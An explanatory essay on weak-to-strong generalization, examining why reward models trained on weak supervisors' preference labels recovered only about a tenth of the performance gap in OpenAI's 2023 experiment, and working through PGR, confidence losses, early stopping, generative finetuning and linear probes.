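# Why reward modeling showed the weakest weak-to-strong gains

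## How a weak model supervises a strong one, and how a reward model is trained

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model trained on a weaker model's predictions to outperform that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They labelled data with small language models and then trained much larger models on those labels. The larger models outperformed the small ones in nearly every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. Gains were especially poor when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. A model that makes this prediction is called a reward model, and the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback depends on having a good one.

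### Why a small model stands in for a person

Developers steer today's assistants largely by having people rate a model's answers and using training to reinforce the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Here the human is the weaker party, and it is unclear what a model would learn from labels that are often wrong.

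In 2023 this was hard to study directly, so the OpenAI researchers used a small model in place of the human and a larger model in place of the system that has outgrown human supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the same substitution, with the strong model standing in for the much-smarter-than-human models that people may one day have to oversee. The setup works with any two models of different ability, and the experiments run quickly because no people are involved. Correct labels also exist, so researchers can check how well the strong model did.

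A strong model trained on bad labels could learn to copy its teacher, mistakes included, because it is trained to match those labels. Or it could use the labels as a rough indication of which task to do, if it already knows how to do that task. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that came with the paper, describes the second outcome as the hope. A large model learns a lot in pretraining, the long first stage in which it is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, so the weak teacher would only need to elicit a skill the model already has.

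Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in the analogy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy a small model's errors. Today's models have also read a lot of human-level work on the tasks being tested, whereas superhuman ability may never appear in any training text and could be harder to draw out. Both problems would make the 2023 results look better than those of humans supervising superhuman models.

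### Three training runs and one score

In each experiment, the researchers run three rounds of finetuning on a dataset whose labels they treat as correct (the ground truth). Finetuning means training a pretrained model further on a specific task.

| Run | Model | Labels it trains on | Part of the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor | small | ground truth | first half |
| Strong student | large | the weak supervisor's predictions | second half |
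| Strong ceiling | large, same as the student | ground truth | second half |

Researchers split the data in half so that the weak labels reflect the weak supervisor's actual ability. A model that has already trained on an example may reproduce the correct label from memory, which would make its predictions look far more reliable than its ability warrants. The weak supervisor therefore trains on one half, and its predictions on the other half become the weak labels. According to BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, the ceiling model trains on the correct answers to the same questions that the weak supervisor labelled. The student and ceiling therefore differ only in the labels they train on. The researchers then score all three models against the ground truth on a separate test set. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses separate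 training splits for the teacher and the student, and holds out further data for testing.

The baseline method, usually called naive finetuning, trains the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no correction.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "student", "weak" and "ceiling" are the three models' test performances, usually accuracies. The denominator is the gap between the small model's performance and the large model's performance when trained on good labels. The numerator is how much of that gap the student closed when trained on the small model's flawed labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test examples right, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%. The gap is 10 points and the student closed 1 of them, so the PGR is 1/10, or 10%.

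A PGR of 100% means the student performed as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A PGR of zero means it did no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse. Because PGR is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the ceiling is barely above the weak supervisor's performance. This matters for the public preference datasets that researchers turned to in 2026.

The research group EleutherAI points out that a student model reproducing the weak supervisor's predictions perfectly, errors included, gets a PGR of exactly zero. The method therefore works only if the student partly fails at its training objective, which is to match those predictions. The PGR also can't be computed for a model whose work no human could judge, because nobody would have the correct labels for the ceiling run.

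### What a reward model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

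*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential case, used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, with people writing many of the example answers. For the second step, it had people rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, then split each ranking into pairs. The third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model trained in the second step replaces human judgment there, so its errors pass into the chatbot.

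Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of a larger set of finishing stages, alongside plain instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. Human preferences are now used mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. The "ground truth" label in reward modeling is therefore a record of which of two answers a particular person picked, rather than a fact about the subject, as it would be in a science quiz.

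Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step and measured only the reward model's accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Random guessing would give 50%.

### From two scores to one loss

A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a score for every possible next word or word fragment. To build a reward model, Burns and colleagues replaced that layer with a much smaller one, called a scalar head because it outputs a single number. The model now reads a conversation followed by a candidate answer and produces that number.

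A preference comparison has two answers, so the model runs twice, once on the conversation with answer 1 and once on the conversation with answer 2. These are the two forward passes. The answers never go into the model together; each gets its score alone, and the comparison happens afterwards by subtraction:

p = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and p is the predicted probability that a person would choose answer 2. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give p = 50%, a one-point lead for answer 2 gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

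Lambert derives the formula from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and competitor 2 beats competitor 1 with probability s₂ / (s₁ + s₂). If we write each strength as s = e^r, so that r can be any number, dividing the top and bottom by e^(r₂) gives the sigmoid of r₂ − r₁. The score difference r₂ − r₁ is the logarithm of the odds that competitor 2 wins. Only this difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

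With human labels, training then minimises −log p when the person chose answer 2, and −log(1 − p) when the person chose answer 1. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's choice, and it grows quickly when the model confidently predicted the other answer.

Weak labels need a slightly more general version, because the weak supervisor's output is a probability q and not a choice. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write out the loss for the student, following the 2023 experiment:

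loss = −[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

This is the cross-entropy between the weak label q and the student's prediction p. The label is "soft" because it reflects the weak model's confidence, which is low at q = 0.55 and high at q = 0.95. If q is exactly 1 or 0, one of the two terms is zero and the formula reduces to the one for human labels.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer 1 is two sentences long and correct. Answer 2 is long and well formatted, but it recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. A person comparing the two chooses answer 1.

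The weak supervisor scores answer 1 at 0.4 and answer 2 at 1.0. The difference is 0.6, so the weak label is q = σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, which mildly and mistakenly favors the long answer. Suppose the strong student, at this point in training, scores the answers 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is −1.0, so p = σ(−1.0) ≈ 0.27, which puts 73% probability on answer 1, the one the person chose.

The student is right, but its loss against the weak label is −[0.65 · log 0.27 + 0.35 · log 0.73] ≈ 0.96, using natural logarithms. If the student had copied the weak supervisor and predicted 0.65, its loss would have been about 0.65, the lowest value this label allows. So the training step raises the score of the bad answer relative to the good one. If the label had been the human's choice, the student's loss would have been 0.31, and the step would have raised the score of the good answer relative to the bad one.

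One mislabeled pair has little effect on the student, which trains on many thousands of pairs. The weak supervisor labels most of them correctly, so the student may still end up better than its supervisor. That depends on whether the student learns people's preferences from the labels more easily than it learns the supervisor's biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

### Salience and the puzzle

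A concept is salient to a model when training can easily draw it out of what the model has already learned. According to EleutherAI, weak-to-strong gains occur because the strong model easily learns a task that is salient to it, but may not easily learn the weak model's imperfect rules of thumb.

That account fits the language benchmarks in the 2023 experiment, where large students typically recovered about half of the performance gap with naive finetuning. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the same procedure recovered roughly a tenth. Burns and colleagues could not explain the difference and listed it as an open question, along with how best to define salience. Human preference may not be a very salient concept to a pretrained model. The comparison labels could also be at fault, since people disagree about which answer is better and a weak supervisor adds errors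 of its own. Or a pretrained model may be a poor starting point for learning what people want from an assistant, because it has learned to continue any text, whatever its quality. These explanations overlap, so an experiment that supports one will often fit another, but they call for different remedies.

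## OpenAI's 2023 experiment on ChatGPT preference data

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further. The models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in scale. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model in the series that is roughly comparable to GPT-2.

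The preference data combined several datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The data is proprietary, so outside groups can't rerun the experiment. Le and colleagues, for instance, had to train their supervisor, student and ceiling models on other preference data.

Burns and colleagues trained every reward model for one epoch (a single pass through its data), updating its weights after each batch of 220 comparisons. For these models, they did not use early stopping, the common practice of halting training when performance on held-out examples stops improving.

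The researchers compared the results with two other kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. They turned each dataset into a yes/no task with roughly equal numbers of both answers. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into several yes/no questions, each about whether one proposed answer was correct. The second was chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model reads the moves of a game and must write the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles and were tested on another 5,000.

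### Naive finetuning on the three kinds of task

Students beat their supervisors on the preference data too, but the share of the gap they closed was much smaller.

| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Change in PGR as the student gets larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks (median) | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | falls |
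| ChatGPT comparisons | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | roughly flat |

A PGR of 10% is a very small gain here because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. The reward-model accuracies that Burns and colleagues plot lie between about 60% and 72%. With a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling at 70%, which are made-up but realistic numbers, a PGR of 10% puts the student at 62.8%, less than one extra correct answer per hundred comparisons. A gap this small also makes the PGR unstable, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single pairing.

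On language tasks, larger students gained more from the same weak labels, as one would hope if large models already know how to do the task. On chess puzzles, however, accuracy for a given supervisor flattened as the student grew, although the ceiling kept rising. Some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no finetuning. The pretraining data included games by strong players, so the large models could already solve many puzzles, and the bad labels probably made them worse.

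The PGR on the preference data fits neither pattern because it was low for large and small students alike, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. In chess, a supervisor close in size could bring the PGR above 40%. The size gap between supervisor and student is therefore unlikely to explain why the reward models did badly.

### Why bootstrapping didn't help

The chess results suggested replacing one large jump in model size with several small ones, a method called bootstrapping. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student and trained in three rounds, each with 50,000 new puzzles.

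Bootstrapping worked in chess, where accuracy kept rising with student size past the point where naive finetuning levelled off. In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, it gave small improvements on language and none on preference data. The researchers conjecture that bootstrapping helps only when the performance gap recovered (PGR) shrinks as the gap between the two models widens, which happened in chess but not in the other two settings.

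That explanation seems incomplete, because a chain of models can raise the final PGR even when the PGR of each step is constant. Suppose the supervisor gets 62% of comparisons right, and the three models above it have ceilings of 64%, 66% and 68%. If the largest model trains directly on the supervisor's labels and recovers 10% of the gap, it reaches 62.6%. If each model in the chain instead recovers 10% of the gap between its own teacher and its own ceiling, the three models reach 62.2%, 62.6% and 63.1%, and the final PGR nearly doubles to 19%.

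Either the later rounds recovered less than the first, or the improvement was too small to see. Half a point of accuracy would be easy to miss in a preliminary experiment. But the later rounds may well have been worse. The intermediate models learn from weak labels and pass on their errors, which a model only slightly larger may copy easily.

### The confidence loss

The biggest improvement on language tasks came from changing the loss. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, including when it disagrees with the label. With p as the student's predicted probability and q as the weak label, as before, the loss is

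loss = (1 − α) · CE(q, p) + α · CE(h, p)

CE(target, prediction) is the cross-entropy from the previous section. h is the student's own prediction p rounded to a hard answer, 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The researchers set t separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fall above it, which stops the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time. The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

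The two terms combine into one, because cross-entropy is linear in its target. The student is in effect training towards a blend of the two answers:

target = (1 − α) · q + α · h

In the wool jumper example, the supervisor gives the worse answer a probability of 0.65 (q) and the student gives it 0.27 (p), so naive finetuning moves the student towards the supervisor's mistake. With the confidence loss and a threshold near 0.5, the student's hardened prediction (h) is 0. At α = 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 0.16, which is below p, so the training step makes the student more confident in the good answer.

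The same arithmetic can also reinforce the student's errors. Suppose that on another pair the supervisor is right, with q = 0.35, and the student is wrong, with p = 0.73. Then h is 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 ≈ 0.84, so training moves the student further from the correct answer. Once α reaches 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 50% as h, however confident the weak label is. The weak labels can therefore outweigh the student's prediction only early in training, while α is below 0.5.

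It follows that the method needs a student whose confident guesses are mostly right. This is an inference from the formula and not something Burns and colleagues tested on preference data. It can be made more exact. On a two-way task, whenever the student and the supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share D of the test items, and the student is right on a share r of those, then

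student accuracy − weak accuracy = D · (2r − 1)

If a language task has a supervisor at 65%, a ceiling at 90% and a PGR of 50%, the student is 12.5 points better than its supervisor. If the two disagree on a quarter of the items, the student is right in 75% of those disagreements (r = 75%), so it does better by keeping its own answers. The reward model in the earlier illustration gains only 0.8 points. If it disagrees with its supervisor on 15% of comparisons, r is about 53%, so keeping its own answers in those cases is little better than flipping a coin.

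The reported results fit this reading. On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, which have less knowledge, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues write that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", but give no numbers.

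Other groups have had mixed results with the confidence loss. EleutherAI tried several changes to weak-to-strong training on 21 language datasets, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the loss on public comparisons about harmlessness, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising the three larger ones, and found a modest gain. So the loss can help on some preference data. But the GPT-2 models are small and date from 2019, the student trained on only 4,000 comparisons, and the labels concern only harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about why the loss failed on ChatGPT's data.

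Burns and colleagues also tried using the supervisor's confidence instead of the student's, training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. On language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. A weak reward model with accuracy in the low 60s is in the range where filtering helped, so filtering looks worth trying on preference data.

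In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter one. When the strong model used only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence, it scored 70.6 on harmlessness data and 58.7 on helpfulness data, against 66.9 and 52.3 with all of the labels. The study calls this score Gold Reward Accuracy, and it can't be compared directly with the 2023 accuracies. Still, the gain from discarding 70% of the labels suggests that many of the weak supervisor's preference labels do harm.

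### How much does copying explain?

The gains may have been weak because the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, it would in theory copy them perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In practice the data is limited, and whether the student copies them depends partly on when training stops.

During training, Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted human choices. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the single epoch. The student first learned something useful from the labels, then learned the supervisor's errors. It wasn't memorizing particular examples, since it had seen each one at most once.

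To measure the cost, they looked up the point in training at which each student was most accurate against the ground truth, and scored it there. This is cheating, because in the situation that the experiment is meant to imitate nobody has the ground truth. But it gives an idea of how much a perfect stopping rule could add:

- On preference data, ideal stopping raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points over the end of training.
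- On language tasks, it raised the PGR by about 15 points over the end of training, and by about 10 points over a legitimate rule that stops according to the weak labels.

The 5-point figure for preference data may even be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favors lucky ones. Adding 5 points to a PGR of about 10% gives about 15%, still far below what large students got on language tasks. Five points is a large improvement relative to where the reward models started, so copying does matter. But the kind of copying that sets in late in training, and that a stopping rule could prevent, doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

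Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer, is a second and more direct measure of copying. A student that was always right would agree with a supervisor of 62% accuracy on 62% of items. If the two agreed on 85%, they would share the same wrong answer on at least 23% of items. With naive finetuning, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task. So students do copy some errors on all three.

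The OpenAI researchers also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did. They call this surprising, since larger models have more capacity to fit the labels and nothing in the training discouraged them from doing so. The trend was strongest on items the supervisor got wrong. It held for language tasks and chess, and the reward models showed a similar trend. One possible reason is that a large model has difficulty reproducing a small model's mistakes from limited data. In separate tests with artificial label errors, students performed better when the errors were harder to imitate.

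For the reward models, this is hard to reconcile with copying as the main cause. If copying were limiting the students, the largest ones, which copy least, should recover more of the gap. They did on language tasks, but on preference data the PGR stayed at roughly 10%. In the formula above, D went up with size because the larger reward models departed from their supervisor more often, but the gain grew only about as fast as the gap itself. Many of these departures seem to have been away from the human choice, as one would expect if the students lacked a clear representation of what people prefer.

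Yao and colleagues have a theorem that makes the same connection from the other side. They consider a student whose pretrained layers stay fixed while only a final layer trains, and they reverse the usual loss, so that the student's own probabilities determine which errors count most. The student then concentrates on the supervisor's confident predictions and doesn't have to reproduce its whole spread of probabilities. Under these conditions

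KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. So disagreement always pays off.

The guarantee assumes that some final layer can turn the pretrained model's internal representation into exactly the right answers, and that the possible final layers form a convex set, which holds for linear ones. A large model may come close to meeting the first assumption for yes/no science questions. This is much less certain for human preferences between chatbot answers, and if the representation lacks the concept, disagreeing with the supervisor isn't guaranteed to help. In experiments on harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, Yao and colleagues found that the reversed KL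 loss did better than the ordinary one in all 12 pairings of GPT-2 models. With reversed losses, the student matched or beat its supervisor in 10 of the 12, so the guarantee didn't always carry over even there.

### Differences in how the models trained

Preference modeling and the language tasks differ in most of the details of training as well as in the task, so the gap between 10% and 50% may not be due to the task alone.

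| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Preference comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | yes, using weak labels | no | no |
| Weak label | a probability | a single move | a probability |
| Model output | one of two classes | a move, as text | one score per answer, then a subtraction |
| Student in the paper's headline chart | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-level model |

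On language tasks, ideal early stopping beat training to the end by about 15 points and beat stopping on weak labels by about 10, so stopping on weak labels, the legitimate rule, gained roughly 5 points. On preference data, even ideal early stopping gained only about 5. Applying the same rule in both settings would therefore close very little of the gap between them.

The number of epochs probably doesn't explain the weak gains. More passes over weak labels give a student more time to learn the supervisor's errors, and the reward models had the fewest passes. With batches of 220 and one epoch, a reward model also makes about one fourteenth as many weight updates as a language model would on the same number of examples. The ceiling model trained the same way, so it isn't obvious whether this hurts the student or the ceiling model more.

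Later researchers have mostly kept these differences. Yao and colleagues train for one epoch to reduce overfitting, citing the 2023 experiment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses two epochs and batches of 32 for language tasks, and one epoch and batches of 16 for reward modeling. Training on both kinds of task with the same recipe would be worthwhile and would take little compute at this scale.

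The way a reward model produces its answer could matter more. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave the model an output layer with two classes, initialized with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so the output already has some connection to no and yes before any training. For reward models, they initialized the single output with the weights of an arbitrary token, so the score initially has no particular meaning. Training on the weak labels then has to both establish what the score means and steer it towards human preference. This would make noisy labels more damaging, though whether it lowers PGR by much is a guess.

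The smaller student used for preference data probably explains little of the weak gain. The headline chart pairs a GPT-2-level supervisor with a GPT-3.5-level student for preference data and with GPT-4 for the other tasks, but performance gap recovered (PGR) on preference data stayed flat as student size increased.

The language result is a median over 22 datasets, while the preference result comes from one mixture of datasets, so the experiment can't show whether human preferences are hard to elicit or these particular comparisons are hard. The researchers also tuned the settings of their methods on smaller models and on 8 of the language datasets, so it isn't too surprising that their loss worked best on the language tasks.

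Finally, the language tasks may have shown larger gains because GPT-4 had seen similar questions before. Questions like those in the science benchmark almost certainly occur in its pretraining data, on forums for example, while ChatGPT's private comparisons presumably don't. In one experiment without this kind of exposure, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two newer models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet got 56.6% right. The two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, which gives PGRs of about 58% and 42%. A student can therefore recover around half of the gap on a task that never appeared in its pretraining, so lack of exposure alone can't explain a PGR of 10%. Object categories may be more natural to learn from photographs than human preferences are to learn from text.

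### Does the weak supervisor have the right preferences to pass on?

The analysis so far treats copying as a failure, but one commenter on the paper questioned this in the case of preferences. If a superintelligent model trained on our preferences reproduced them, that might sound like good news, because it would be taking them as they are and not as a flawed approximation of something else. Copying is bad in the narrower case where the teacher wants the right things but doesn't understand the task well enough to tell which answer serves them, as when a person has to choose between two programs too complicated to read.

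A commenter doubted that the small supervisor, a GPT-2-level reward model, has "the right values" and merely lacks the skill to apply them. It may have learned something else entirely, in which case the student couldn't recover the right values from its labels.

The supervisor trained on real human choices and beats chance on new ones, so its labels carry information about what people prefer. It doesn't need values of its own. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion post to the paper, describes the goal as getting the strong model to do what it would have done if trained on ground truth. In the post's example, the concept is truth. People train the model on questions they can answer and hope it applies the same concept to questions they can't. For this to work, the labels only have to point to the right concept more clearly than to any other.

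Burns and colleagues also list the abilities they would most like to elicit from a superhuman model, mostly judgments such as whether a statement is true, whether code contains a backdoor, or whether an action endangers people. They explicitly assume that nobody has to resolve the hard philosophical questions about human values first.

This works better for truth than for ChatGPT preference data. A supervisor that is right 62% of the time might have a rough sense of what makes an answer helpful, or it might equally have learned that people tend to pick the longer answer. Either would beat chance, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one it learned. If the labels mostly reflect the length rule, a student that interprets them perfectly will learn that rule, and we should expect a low PGR. The objection therefore offers a plausible reason why this particular task went badly, without undermining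 the general method.

The commenter suggested dropping labels that nobody trusts and telling an instruction-following model in plain words what people want. The 2023 experiment provides little evidence about this approach, since the researchers tried prompting on only seven of the language tasks.

Burns and colleagues did not determine the cause, but in the 2024 conference version of the paper they suggest low salience as one "possible reason" for the poor result. To test this, they had the student read the ChatGPT conversations as ordinary text, without the human ratings, before it trained on any weak labels.

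## Generative finetuning on the text of the comparisons

Under the salience explanation, weak-to-strong generalization depends mainly on what the student already knows. If a pretrained model already has a clear concept of "an answer that people would prefer", labels that are right 62% of the time may well be enough to elicit it. Otherwise, the student has to learn the concept from the labels, which reflect the supervisor's biases as well as people's preferences.

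The language tasks seem to be the favorable case. On seven of them, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labeled examples in the prompt and did no finetuning. Small models did badly, but the largest came close to finetuned models on many of the tasks. A model that needs only five examples must already have learned most of the task. The researchers report no such test on the ChatGPT comparisons, where they instead worked indirectly, trying to make preference more salient and checking whether weak labels then worked better.

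### Training on the text without the preferences

The idea came from an older finding that Burns and colleagues cite. A language model trained to predict the text of online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment, without any labels showing which reviews were positive. Training on text in which a property varies may be enough for a model to represent that property clearly.

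Developers usually start a reward model from a model that has already trained on demonstrations of good answers. That would have added new human supervision, so the OpenAI researchers reused the comparison data instead. Each record holds a conversation that ends with the user's message, two or more candidate answers, and people's choices between them. The procedure was as follows:

1. Pair each conversation with every one of its candidate answers, including the answers that people ranked worst, and discard the preferences.
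2. Train the base model to predict this text, with the same objective as in pretraining.
3. Swap the output layer for a scalar head and train on the weak labels as before.
4. For the ceiling, do the first two steps in the same way and then train on the human choices.

The loss in the second step is

loss = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the t-th word or word fragment of the text. Human ratings don't appear in it. In the wool jumper example, the student reads the question followed by the short correct answer, and reads it again followed by the long answer that recommends a hot wash. Training makes both answers more probable, and nothing tells the student which one the person chose. If the researchers had kept only the winning answers, the text itself would have given the preferences away.

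Generative finetuning raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Naive finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap, so this implies a PGR of around 20% to 30%. Adding ideal early stopping brought the PGR to about 30% to 40%, but it isn't a usable method because it needs the ground truth.

Burns and colleagues call this last figure competitive with the language and chess results. That is a bit generous, because large students on language tasks often recovered more than half of the gap without ground-truth help. Still, the figure is a big improvement on 10%, and generative finetuning is the only remedy in the 2023 paper that made a clear difference on preference data. The gains from generative finetuning and early stopping also add up, so generative finetuning doesn't seem to work mainly by preventing the copying that sets in late in training. If it did, early stopping would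 add less.

### Why the ceiling has to move, and the supervisor too

Generative finetuning also improved the ceiling models, which were trained on human labels. The student and the ceiling should differ only in their labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling models the extra step too and measured the gain of 10 to 20 points against this higher ceiling.

Suppose generative finetuning makes every model one point more accurate but doesn't change how well a student uses weak labels.

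| Models that get the extra step | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 62.8% | 70.0% | 10% |
| Student only | 62.0% | 63.8% | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Student and ceiling | 62.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% | 20% |
| All three | 63.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% | 10% |

Comparing the improved student with the old ceiling gives a performance gap recovered of 22.5%, which is too high. Giving the ceiling model the same generative finetuning lowers this only to 20%. Most of the distortion remains because the supervisor didn't get the finetuning, so the student beats it by an additional point that has nothing to do with weak-to-strong generalization.

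The third row is the setup of the main experiment. In the example, a uniform gain of one point raises the PGR by 10 points, and a gain of two points raises it by 18, to 28%. So the published improvement, taken alone, could come from a step that makes all models slightly better without changing generalization.

For this reason, a variant in the paper's appendix is arguably more informative than the main result. In that variant the supervisors get the generative step too, as in the last row of the table, so a gain that was equal for supervisor, student and ceiling would cancel out of the PGR. Burns and colleagues found that the PGR still improved, though they show this only in a plot, without giving a number. The effect must therefore be more than a uniform gain. The student may use the weak labels better after reading the text. A large model may also learn more from the text than a small one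 does, which would raise the student and the ceiling by more than the supervisor and so increase the PGR as well.

### Did it help because preference became more salient?

Burns and colleagues didn't measure salience before and after generative finetuning. They inferred that it had increased because the finetuning helped, but the finetuning might have helped for at least two other reasons.

One possible explanation for the improvement is that generative finetuning gets the base model used to dialogue. A base model has read mostly web pages, books and code, and has to adapt to text in which an assistant answers a user. Without generative finetuning, it adapts while training on weak labels, in a single pass and with a noisy signal. Generative finetuning lets it adapt beforehand with a clean signal, since the training target is always the actual next word. This would help with any task on chat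 data, even predicting whether an answer contains a list. It would also help the ceiling model, which did improve with generative finetuning.

If this counts as an increase in salience because preference has become easier to draw out, then the explanation is about base models' unfamiliarity with chat, not anything special about human preferences. That is closer to the view that pretraining is a poor starting point for learning what people want from an assistant.

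Generative finetuning on unrelated conversations with one answer each could separate the two explanations. It should help about as much as finetuning on the comparisons if familiarity with chat is what matters, and much less if the student needs to see better and worse answers to the same question. The 2023 paper does not include this control.

The other reason is leakage, which the researchers raise themselves. The candidate answers can come from people or from models stronger than the student. Training a model to predict a stronger model's answers passes on some of that model's ability, even with no preference labels. Leakage can also happen less directly. A model predicts the rest of an answer better if it can tell early on whether the author is competent, because competent and incompetent authors continue differently. A representation of the author's competence is probably quite close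 to what human raters reward.

Leakage casts more doubt on generative finetuning as a remedy than on low salience as the explanation. If the student learned from stronger authors what good answers look like, then preference probably did become more salient, which helped the student generalize from the weak labels. But when people supervise a model more capable than any existing author, there will be no answers from stronger authors to finetune on. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with answers from weaker models only, but leave that to future work.

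### What a linear probe measures

Salience is vague as defined so far, and Burns and colleagues tried one way of pinning it down. They asked how well a very simple classifier can read the right answer off the model's internal state. This classifier is called a linear probe. Researchers freeze the model, feed it an example and record the list of numbers h in its last layer, just before the output layer. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b so that

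p = σ(w · h + b)

matches the labels as well as possible. If the probe does as well as finetuning the whole model, the concept is already laid out in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. If it does much worse, finetuning has to reorganize something inside the model first.

Burns and colleagues averaged results over a subset of their language datasets:

- A probe that trained on correct labels, on the activations of the base model, reached 72%.
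- Finetuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%.
- Finetuning on *weak* labels first, and then fitting a probe with correct labels on the resulting model, reached 78%.

The first two figures show that even the language tasks aren't fully linear in the base model. The third is more surprising, because training on flawed labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full finetuning, since (78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.6. It also beat the ordinary weak-to-strong student by a clear margin. Weak labels therefore improved the model's internal representation of the right answer more than the student's predictions showed, because its output layer followed the supervisor. Burns and colleagues point to a related result, in which models that learned misleading cues gave very biased outputs although the desired concept was easy to read from their activations.

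"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests finetuning on weak labels to make the concept linear, then extracting it with a simpler technique. The 78% accuracy isn't a weak-to-strong result, because the final probe needs correct labels.

All of these figures come from language tasks. On preference data, the test would be easy to run, because a reward model's scalar head is already a linear function of h. With the rest of the model frozen, the difference between two scores is

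r₂ − r₁ = w · (h₂ − h₁)

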